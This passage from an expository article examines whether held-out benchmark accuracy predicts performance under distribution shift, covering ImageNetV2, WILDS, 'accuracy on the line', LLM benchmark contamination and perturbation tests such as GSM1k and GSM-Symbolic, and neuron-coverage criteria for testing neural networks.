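That sensitivity led to a reply, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), which argued that the two ImageNet sets did not really match in selection frequency, because ten workers give only a rough estimate of it. Most raw Flickr candidates are poor examples of their class, so many of those that seven workers in ten selected are weaker images that a larger group would have selected less often. ImageNet's own images had already passed one round of filtering, so an original with seven votes is more likely to be a good image that a larger group would have selected more often. Matching the two sets by these votes therefore gives the new test set worse images.

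In a simplified version of the process, the new set is a mixture of the intended distribution and unfiltered Flickr images. With *n* workers per image, the intended distribution has a weight of

$$\frac{n}{n + \alpha + \beta}$$

where α and β describe the spread of quality on Flickr. If both are 2, ten workers give a weight of 10/14, or 71%, and 40 workers give 91%. No finite number of workers removes the bias completely.

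Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to new workers, 40 per image. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, which had previously scored slightly higher. Reweighting the new images to match the originals using these better estimates cut the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical model that also allowed for the noise left in 40 votes cut it to 3.6 points (±1.5). The slope between old and new accuracy fell from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09). Later models therefore no longer clearly improved more on the new set than on the old one, but they did not improve less either, which is still evidence against growing overfitting, though weaker than before.

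The 3.6-point estimate depends on the statistical model, and part of that remaining gap may come from differences between workers that the model leaves out. The correction also doesn't apply to CIFAR-10.1, which was built without selection frequencies. The ImageNetV2 result still matters to anyone who relies on held-out accuracy, because the photographs are valid inputs with correct labels and models get more of them wrong. The reply changes the explanation for the drop, attributing most of it to images that people recognise a little less readily and only a small part to some unknown difference between two supposedly identical collections.

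### Corrupted photographs and unfamiliar hospitals

Other benchmarks shift the images on purpose. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, simulated weather and digital distortions, to each of the 50,000 validation photographs at five levels of severity, which makes 3.75 million images. In the tests by D'Amour and colleagues, ResNet-50 lost about 56 points on this benchmark's pixelated images, nearly five times the average loss on ImageNetV2.

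*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,000 vision transformers, a network design that became common after these benchmarks appeared, on ImageNet-C and seven other shifted datasets. Networks whose ImageNet accuracies lay within 1.39 points of each other, on average, differed by an average of 3.80 points on shifted images, and by up to 11.85 on one kind of shift. On ImageNet-C, the differences between designs grew as the corruption became more severe. All 3,000 networks were extracted from three large trained ones, so they are not independent training runs, but the spread shows that held-out accuracy is still not a close guide to how vision transformers perform on shifted images.

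WILDS is a collection of datasets whose shifts come from real applications. One contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and models are tested on cameras in places that the training data doesn't cover. In another, models train on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and each model is scored on the region of the world where it performs worst. A third, Camelyon17, contains images of small patches of tissue from breast cancer patients, and the model must decide whether each patch contains tumour. Its shifted test set comes from a hospital that supplied no training data and that stained and scanned its slides differently.

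In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained many kinds of network on Camelyon17. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored between about 50% and 95% at the new one. Guessing would score 50%, since there are only two answers. Some of this spread is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, but the spread remained large after averaging each type of model over ten training runs. Randomly altering the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

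Another possible cause is that patches from the same slide look alike, so the test set has far fewer independent examples than patches. To test this, Miller and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 test set from altered copies of a few images. Accuracy on shifted data then varied much more between models, and the effect was stronger than when they built the training set that way.

### Accuracy on the line

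Miller and colleagues found that accuracy fell predictably under most of the shifts they studied, though Camelyon17 was an exception. They trained models on one distribution, varying the design, settings, random seed, amount of training data, and length of training. They then plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on a held-out test set on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on a shifted test set on the vertical axis. The study covered over 3,000 models, including older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. For many shifts, nearly all the points lay on a single line below the diagonal, and changing a model's settings or giving it more training data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

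The line is straight only after the accuracies are rescaled. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a gain from 98% to 99% is harder than one from 60% to 61%. The probit scale allows for this by stretching the ends of the range. It replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left: 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, and about 2 for 97.7%. The R² values in the table give the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for on this scale.

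| Training data | Shifted test set | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

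Recht and colleagues had already sketched how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and each model has a skill *s*. The model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ(*z*) is the share of the standard bell curve below *z*. Averaging over all the images gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

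The probit is the inverse of Φ, so the probit of accuracy is a linear function of *s*. The same holds on a second test set with a different μ and σ, so probit accuracy on one test set is a linear function of probit accuracy on the other.

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the slope on the probit scale is exactly 1, and every model drops by the same amount. The CIFAR-10 results come close to this. The best model lost 2.9 percentage points and the weakest lost 15.4, but on the probit scale they lost 0.45 and 0.50. The slope of 1.69 in raw accuracy therefore doesn't have to mean that better models resist the shift better, because the same added difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer points when accuracy is close to 100%.

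Miller and colleagues proved a similar result for linear classifiers on data from two bell-shaped distributions, provided that the direction of the shift is random and independent of the models. Their theory also suggests why Gaussian noise breaks the pattern. This noise alters each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph vary together. When they instead added noise with the same correlations between pixels as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

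Pretraining, in which a model first learns from another, usually larger dataset, sometimes moved models off the line. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further stayed on the usual line for re-collected CIFAR-10 images and for satellite images, but followed a different line for wildlife camera images. ImageNet models that labelled CIFAR-10 images without further training lost less accuracy on the re-collected set than the usual line predicts. Most current vision models are pretrained on large, varied datasets, so a line fitted to models trained on a single dataset may not describe them. A CIFAR-10 model with adversarial training, a defence against deliberately altered inputs, fell almost exactly on the line for CIFAR-10.1.

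### When the relation weakens or reverses

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that the relation between accuracy on familiar and new hospitals can be negative on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer many times for one to ten passes over the data. For nearly all ten networks, the versions that were more accurate on the familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate on the new one. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals varied little, so the team also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These layers covered a wider range of accuracies and showed the downward trend clearly.

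This is easy to miss when comparing only finished models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the trend disappeared. The points formed a vertical band because the networks had similar held-out accuracy but widely varying accuracy at the new hospital. Four of five further datasets also showed some degree of reversal. In one, which shows birds against land or water backgrounds, stopping training at the best held-out accuracy gave a model that did worse on the shifted data than one from another point in training.

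Wrong labels in the training data may be one reason that accuracy on a shifted test set sometimes falls as held-out accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) coloured handwritten digits so that colour partly predicted the label, corrupted some of the labels, and trained networks until they made no errors on the training set. The link between colour and label was weaker in the shifted test set. Held-out and shifted accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but shifted accuracy fell as held-out accuracy rose when many were. The team found the same negative relation across over 400 networks trained on satellite images, when they added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and let the networks memorise it. Networks that did not fully memorise the noisy labels kept a positive relation, though it was weaker than with clean labels.

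The mechanism involves nuisance features, which are properties of the input that have nothing to do with the correct label. No real feature explains why a particular picture has the wrong label, so a model can fit it only by using accidental details of that picture. These details do little harm on held-out data, but a shift may change them all. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and answer according to the sign of the total. Take an input with a positive total, and suppose the shift tends to push the nuisance features against their weights. Under their conditions, the probability that the shift flips the answer is at least 1 − e^−Γ, where

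$$\Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

Here *k* is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, and the sizes of their weights lie between τ and *M*. γ measures how directly the average shift opposes those weights, σ measures how much the shift varies, and *C* is the largest positive total for any input. With τ = *M* = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and *C* = 10, the classifier gets at least 34% of such inputs wrong after the shift if it uses 30 nuisance features, and at least 89% if it uses 50.

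More data doesn't necessarily help, because at a fixed rate of wrong labels, a larger training set contains more of them to memorise. In the team's simulations, a larger set raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data. However, a noise level of 0.5 is extreme, and the link between region and label in the satellite images was artificial, so these experiments establish a cause but don't show how often it operates in ordinary datasets.

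Other researchers suspect that the choice of test sets produces the linear relationship between accuracy on original and shifted data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks show this relationship clearly because their shifts leave misleading cues intact. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* uses the familiar example of cows on grass. Photographs of cows in a different country's pastures would be a shift, but a model that relied on the grass would still score well. Testing it on photographs of cows on sand would reveal that reliance.

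Salaudeen argues in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a benchmark is useful only if the link between such a cue and the label reverses or becomes much weaker in the shifted data. Benchmarks with a reversal do not show a strong positive line between original and shifted accuracy. They can show that a model depends on the cue, but not how often this will cause errors in use. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best training methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another. They advise developers to rely on the benchmark that most resembles their own problem.

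### Ranking models and vouching for one

Where the line fits well, a developer can use held-out accuracy to rank models. If two ImageNet models are ten points apart, the better one will very probably also do better on re-collected photographs. The line can also predict a score. For example, the formula for ImageNetV2 predicts about 69% on the new set for a model that scores 80% on the original. But fitting a line requires labeling shifted images and testing many models on them, and each shift has its own line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rate at which pairs of models agree can follow a similar line, which in some cases avoids the need for labels.

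Small differences in accuracy between models are less reliable, even with an R² of 0.99, because that figure describes models spread over a wide range of accuracies. Two of the CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues tested, DARC and ShakeDrop, scored 96.6% and 96.9% on the original test set, a difference within sampling error. On the new test set they scored 89.5% and 92.3%. A narrow range of accuracies also helps explain why Ho and colleagues found only a modest correlation among their transformers, most of which had similar ImageNet accuracy. Developers choosing between leading models are usually comparing similarly close scores.

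The ranking of models can also reverse on a subset of the shifted data even when the fit across the whole set is good, as in the chest X-rays described earlier. Salaudeen and colleagues found such subsets in several widely used benchmarks, and some made up more than half of the shifted data.

For a single model, the line gives no guarantee on a shift that nobody has measured. A hospital offered a tissue classifier with 95% held-out accuracy cannot tell from that figure whether the classifier will be right on 95% of the hospital's own slides or do no better than chance. To find out, the hospital would have to label some of its slides and test the classifier on them.

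## How language models score when benchmark questions are altered

The developer of an image classifier can usually check that no test photograph was in the training set. Large language models are trained on much of the public web, which contains the questions and answers of many public benchmarks, so their test sets may not be held out. Contamination is the presence of test material in training data. Researchers look for its effects by altering the questions or writing new ones.

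### Test questions in the training data

Developers usually search their training data for overlap with benchmarks and delete the documents that match. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, describes a filter that looks for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) shared with a benchmark question. It flagged at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data. According to the report, the filter misses paraphrased or translated questions.

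Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such filters miss. They searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are texts that teach the solution to a test question in different words. The search covered a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from later stages. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

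They then trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, even though the added data contained no duplicates of questions from the second half. It did not rise on a related benchmark, although Olmo 3 scored close to chance there. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the team estimated for real training data, accuracy on the half without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points.

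Some models can reproduce test sets from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models (models without later training to follow instructions) some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of the test questions in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems, along with their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 0.8%. Marking every reproduced question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points. This correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them.

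### Memory and sensitivity

A model that has memorised answers should score lower on new questions of equal difficulty. If a model is merely sensitive to wording or numbers, altering the questions will change which ones it answers correctly but may hardly affect its average score.

If a model scores higher on the original questions than its average on altered versions, this suggests that it memorised the originals. Variation in its scores across the altered versions suggests sensitivity to the changes, since the model has seen none of these versions. Both conclusions depend on the altered questions being valid and no harder than the originals.

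### Newly written questions

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied the approach that Recht and colleagues had used for ImageNet. They paid people to write, without help from any language model, 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, which together form GSM1k. In one problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, so each share must sell for $44.

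The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. The team also dropped some problems so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new problems were not noticeably harder.

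The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Most versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, but the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no loss. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half the new problems, so it had not simply memorised answers.

Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test set tended to lose more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that memorisation explains part of the drop. But one of the models that lost most gave the test set a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models, whose training data contained a few GSM8K problems, lost very little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on problems similar to those in GSM8K or chosen the version of a model that did best on it.

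### New names and numbers

Templates are an easier way to produce new questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled each template in 50 ways. One question is how much a 60-minute phone call costs at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. Another version might have a 40-minute call at different rates, but the steps would be the same.

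This gave 50 test sets, each with 100 questions, one from every template. The team tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows six of them, with the standard deviation across the 50 sets in brackets. The last column gives results from a further test that added an irrelevant clause to each question.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
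|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% (3.0) | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% (3.4) | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% (2.9) | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% (1.9) | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% (1.6) | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% (1.8) | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning. The spread shows that some answers change with the numbers, since a model that got every version of a template right or every version wrong would have the same score on all 50 sets. But the spread is no larger than the ordinary sampling error of a 100-question test. Gemma's standard deviation was 3.0 points, while 100 unrelated questions, each with a 79% chance of a correct answer, would give 4.1.

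The original score has sampling error too, because it comes from only 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated it as exact when they tested whether the drops were statistically significant, and found that most were. The ICLR Blogposts article *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* used their study as an example of weak statistics and argued for a test that allows for error in both scores. Under that test, the drops were not significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this result follows from the test's assumptions, but do not think that extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point.

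Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the open models again. Their analysis gave each template its own difficulty, so it compared versions of the same question. Only eight models showed a significant change, even without a correction for testing 20.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contained larger numbers, which small models handle less well. They measured the size of the numbers by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. A question containing 44 and 58 scores 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.40, and one containing 144 and 158 scores 4.36. After they allowed for this difference, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For two of the eight, they found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion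 parameters and none was recent, so the reanalysis corrects the 2024 result but does not show how current models perform.

### Irrelevant clauses

The last column of the table comes from GSM-NoOp, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a statement to each question that should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

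Adding an irrelevant detail to a question, such as the small size of some kiwis, lowered scores far more than changing the numbers did. Giving the models eight solved versions of the same question did not generally help. But a reader might reasonably wonder why the question mentions small kiwis, since people usually include a detail in an everyday problem because it matters.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this objection on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones. Accuracy on these fell about as much as in the original study. The replication then used GPT-5.5 to remove every question whose extra clause might reasonably affect the answer, such as a statement that an item had a different price last month. That left 117 questions, including one that mentioned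 a bulk discount for orders of 50 or more when the order was smaller. On these 117, the models lost 0 to 2 points, which is within sampling error.

This test used the version of GPT-4o that was available when the 2024 study came out, so better training does not explain why the model's loss almost disappeared. Ambiguity in the clauses is a more likely cause, but 117 questions are too few to rule out a loss of a few points. Because a language model did the filtering, it may also have kept the clauses that are easiest for language models to ignore. A second model, Claude Opus, often differed from GPT-5.5 on which clauses were irrelevant, but the losses were still within sampling error on the questions it selected.

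Experts who checked six unaltered physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found incorrect reference answers, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in every one. These faults made leading models look considerably weaker than they were.

### Paraphrases and typing errors

A paraphrase changes a question's wording but keeps its meaning. For example, "Which gas do plants absorb from the air?" might become "What gas do plants take in from the atmosphere?" In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They tested 34 models, including Mistral Large, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini itself.

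Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, 28 of the 34 models lost accuracy and one gained. On average, a model's answer changed across the six wordings for between 15% and 30% of questions. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent. Among the smallest models, the less accurate ones were more consistent, because some gave the same wrong answer every time.

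Newer measurements also show smaller effects in stronger models. In one test in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-3.5 got a paraphrase wrong in 21.5% of the cases where it had answered the original correctly, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4.1. But when *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on questions that referred to their subject indirectly, Qwen3-235B lost 14.6 points despite having the highest original score, 83.3%, while GPT-4o's score hardly changed. An indirect reference may add a step to the question, so some of Qwen3-235B's loss could reflect extra difficulty.

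*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied paraphrases, typing errors and other small changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. In a sample checked by humans and automated methods, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the information needed for the answer. The table gives the drop in score from the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks. Word-level changes include typing errors, extra spaces and missing minor words. Padding adds spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the question.

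| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 points | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 points | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered the two commercial models' scores about as much as the open models' scores, so greater ability gave little protection. But these losses come from the worst of several changes, and a typical change does less harm. GPT-5 also ran with almost no reasoning and would probably do better with its usual settings. With step-by-step reasoning, however, Claude Opus 4.5's average loss on three word-level changes fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

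Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. If $p_i$ is the share of versions of question *i* that the model answers correctly, and $\bar p$ is the average over all questions, that share is

$$\frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

Suppose a model always gets six of ten questions right, always gets two wrong, and gets the other two right in half their versions. The average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is then 0.05, and the total variance $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so wording accounts for 24% of the variance. The measured share was over a quarter for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. These figures are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once and some answers may have varied by chance.

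A single change to a benchmark altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Lunardi and colleagues found that rankings of 34 models hardly changed, but those models' accuracy ranged from near chance to 87%, and small drops in accuracy rarely reorder models that far apart.

### The order of the options

Another test reorders the answer options without changing the question. If the correct answer, carbon dioxide, moves from A to C, the model should choose C. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) defines the flip rate as the share of questions for which a model does not choose the same answer in every rotation of the options. On MMLU, asking the questions in two stages lowered GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate substantially without a clear change in its accuracy.

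A model's accuracy can stay about the same even when its individual answers change. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options in questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before and 98.7% after, and the scores of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were just as steady. The leading models in the study changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of their answers. Small models changed 25% to 30%, but their accuracy also stayed about the same because they gained roughly as many correct answers as they lost.

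Small models still change their answers when the options are reordered. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) studied five small models fine-tuned to choose quickly from a list. Shuffling the options changed between 31% and 55% of their answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more options per question.

### Altered tasks for recent models

Grade-school mathematics problems are now too easy to distinguish the best models, so researchers have begun to alter longer tasks. MaxxBench consists of 89 programming tasks with small changes to their requirements or starting code, such as requiring lowercase file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open model, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be somewhat harder, so these drops of 13 and 16 points do not by themselves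 prove memorisation.

There is more direct evidence for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In one task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, an AI agent must harmonise a tune in four parts. The hidden grading program checks that each voice stays within a certain range, but the instructions do not mention the ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it listed all four ranges. While working normally, it stated hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, according to an automated judge that reviewed one attempt at each task.

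*AgentPerturb* (2026) altered single parts of the interaction between an agent and its environment and tested ten leading models from seven companies. Some models had identical scores on the unaltered tasks, but their scores fell by very different amounts after the alterations. The models' robustness ranking also changed from one environment to another.

### From one shifted test to another

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether success on one shifted test set predicts success on another. They fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo 2, on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each model was trained on up to 128 examples from either the SNLI or the MNLI dataset. During training, they repeatedly measured accuracy on that dataset and on seven others.

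Models with higher held-out accuracy also tend to score higher on shifted tests, as in the accuracy-on-the-line studies of image classifiers, so two shifted scores can rise together merely because both follow held-out accuracy. To remove this effect, the team predicted each shifted score from the held-out score at the same point in training and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. For example, if a model with 90% held-out accuracy would normally score 70% on test A and 60% on test B, but scores 74% and 57%, the remainders are +4 and −3 percentage points. The correlation between these remainders over the course of training, called a partial correlation, shows whether the model tends to exceed its predicted score on B when it exceeds its predicted score on A.

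The partial correlations between test sets showed no clear trend. The same pair of test sets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models did not show stronger correlations. A model could also do well on one shifted set and fail on another. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 96.1% on held-out SNLI questions and 86.0% on MNLI, but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would give 50%. PAWS pairs sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

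Boglioni and colleagues studied one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, and they could not establish whether the models had seen the test sets during pretraining. Newer or larger models might behave more consistently. For the models studied, a good score on one shifted test set did not reliably indicate robustness on the others, and the researchers recommend testing on several.

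## Measuring how much of a network a test suite exercises

A shifted test set reveals only the failures that its designers thought to look for. Software testers have the same problem, because they cannot list every situation in which an ordinary program might fail. To help with this, they measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that a test suite runs. Since 2017, researchers have devised similar measures for neural networks. According to Guo and colleagues, who surveyed 89 papers on this kind of testing, the approach assumes that tests are more likely to find errors when they explore more of a model's behaviour.

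### From lines of code to neurons

The simplest kind of code coverage is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that at least one test runs. Suppose a payroll program has a special rule for leap years. If no test uses a date in a leap year, the rule's code never runs, and the tests cannot find a mistake in it. Full coverage does not prove a program correct, because a statement can work for one input and fail for another. But a gap in coverage shows a programmer which code is untested, so they can read it and write a test for it.

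Code coverage does not carry over easily to neural networks. A computer performs the same multiplications and additions for every image it classifies, so a single photograph runs nearly all of a network's code. What a network has learned is stored in its weights, and Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that the flow of control does not represent it. The closest thing to a branch is the ReLU function, which switches each neuron on or off. Most coverage criteria for networks therefore use neuron outputs instead of lines of code.

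Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) argue in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that a neuron is still a poor match for a program statement. A neuron that a tester classes as inactive can affect the network's answer, whereas a statement that does not run has no effect on the result. Neurons in the same layer also process an input jointly, so their outputs are often correlated. And while a programmer can read an unused line of code, a tester usually cannot tell from a neuron's weights what sort of photograph would activate it.

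### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues introduced the first criterion, neuron coverage, in 2017 as part of DeepXplore, a tool that searches for inputs on which similar networks disagree. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one input in the test suite *T*. If *N* is the set of neurons and *f*(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* for input *x*, then

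$$\text{NC}(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : f(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Sun and colleagues use a small network that takes two numbers as input and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The table gives the six neurons' outputs after ReLU for three inputs.

| Input | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
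| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

The first input activates four of the six neurons at a threshold of 0, so neuron coverage is 4/6, or 67%. At a threshold of 0.75, it activates only B2, so coverage is 1/6, or 17%. Adding the second input raises coverage to 100% at the lower threshold and 5/6 at the higher one. The third input activates A2 above 0.75, which raises coverage at the higher threshold to 100% too. No further test can change either figure, however much it differs from the first three.

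K-multisection coverage is a finer measure. The tester first runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest output. The range between them is then split into *k* equal sections, and the criterion counts the sections that at least one test input reaches:

$$\text{KMNC} = \frac{\text{number of sections reached}}{k \times |N|}$$

Suppose the output of neuron B3 ranged from 0 to 10 during training and *k* is 4, so each section is 2.5 wide. The three inputs in the table give outputs of 0.5, 8 and 8. These fall in the first and last sections, so the inputs cover two of B3's four sections.

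Boundary coverage counts the opposite kind of output, one outside the training range. Each neuron has two such regions, one above its highest training output and one below its lowest. If *U* neurons have exceeded their upper limit and *L* neurons have fallen below their lower one, then

$$\text{NBC} = \frac{U + L}{2|N|} \qquad \text{SNAC} = \frac{U}{|N|}$$

The second formula, strong neuron activation coverage, leaves out the lower region. An output of 12 from B3 would count towards both measures. A ReLU neuron's output is never negative, so if its lowest training output was 0, no input can reach its lower region. If this is true of every neuron in a network, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%.

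Another variant, top-*k* neuron coverage, has no threshold. A neuron is covered if it is among the *k* most active in its layer for at least one input.

### Pairs of neurons and surprising inputs

Sun and colleagues adapted a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), from aviation software. It applies to decisions that depend on several conditions, such as "(*a* > 3 or *b* = 0) and *c* ≠ 4". The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For example, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 5, changing *a* from 2 to 5 changes the outcome from false to true, so those two tests cover the first condition.

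In the version for networks, a neuron in one layer plays the part of a condition and a neuron in the next layer plays the part of the decision. Two inputs cover this pair under the sign-sign criterion if three things hold:

- the first neuron's weighted sum changes sign between the two inputs;
- no other neuron in its layer changes sign;
- the second neuron's weighted sum changes sign.

In the small network, the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) cover the pair A1 and B1. A1's sum changes sign, from 0.4 to −1, and so does B1's, from 0.8 to −14. A3's sum stays negative, and A2's goes from 0 to 2, which doesn't count as a sign change because the definition treats zero as positive.

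However, A1 did not cause the change in B1. B1's sum is twice A1's output, minus seven times A2's, plus A3's, so the rise in A2 from 0 to 2 accounts for all of the −14. If only A1 had changed, B1's sum would have been 0, which does not count as a change of sign. MC/DC avoids this problem because a condition is either true or false, whereas a neuron's value can change a lot without changing sign. Sun and colleagues propose three more criteria alongside this one, some of which count changes in value.

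The number of neuron pairs is also a problem. Two adjacent layers with 1,000 neurons each have a million pairs, and using a solver to find inputs that cover them is feasible only for fairly small networks. Yuan and colleagues left the criterion out of their experiments because they found it too slow for modern networks.

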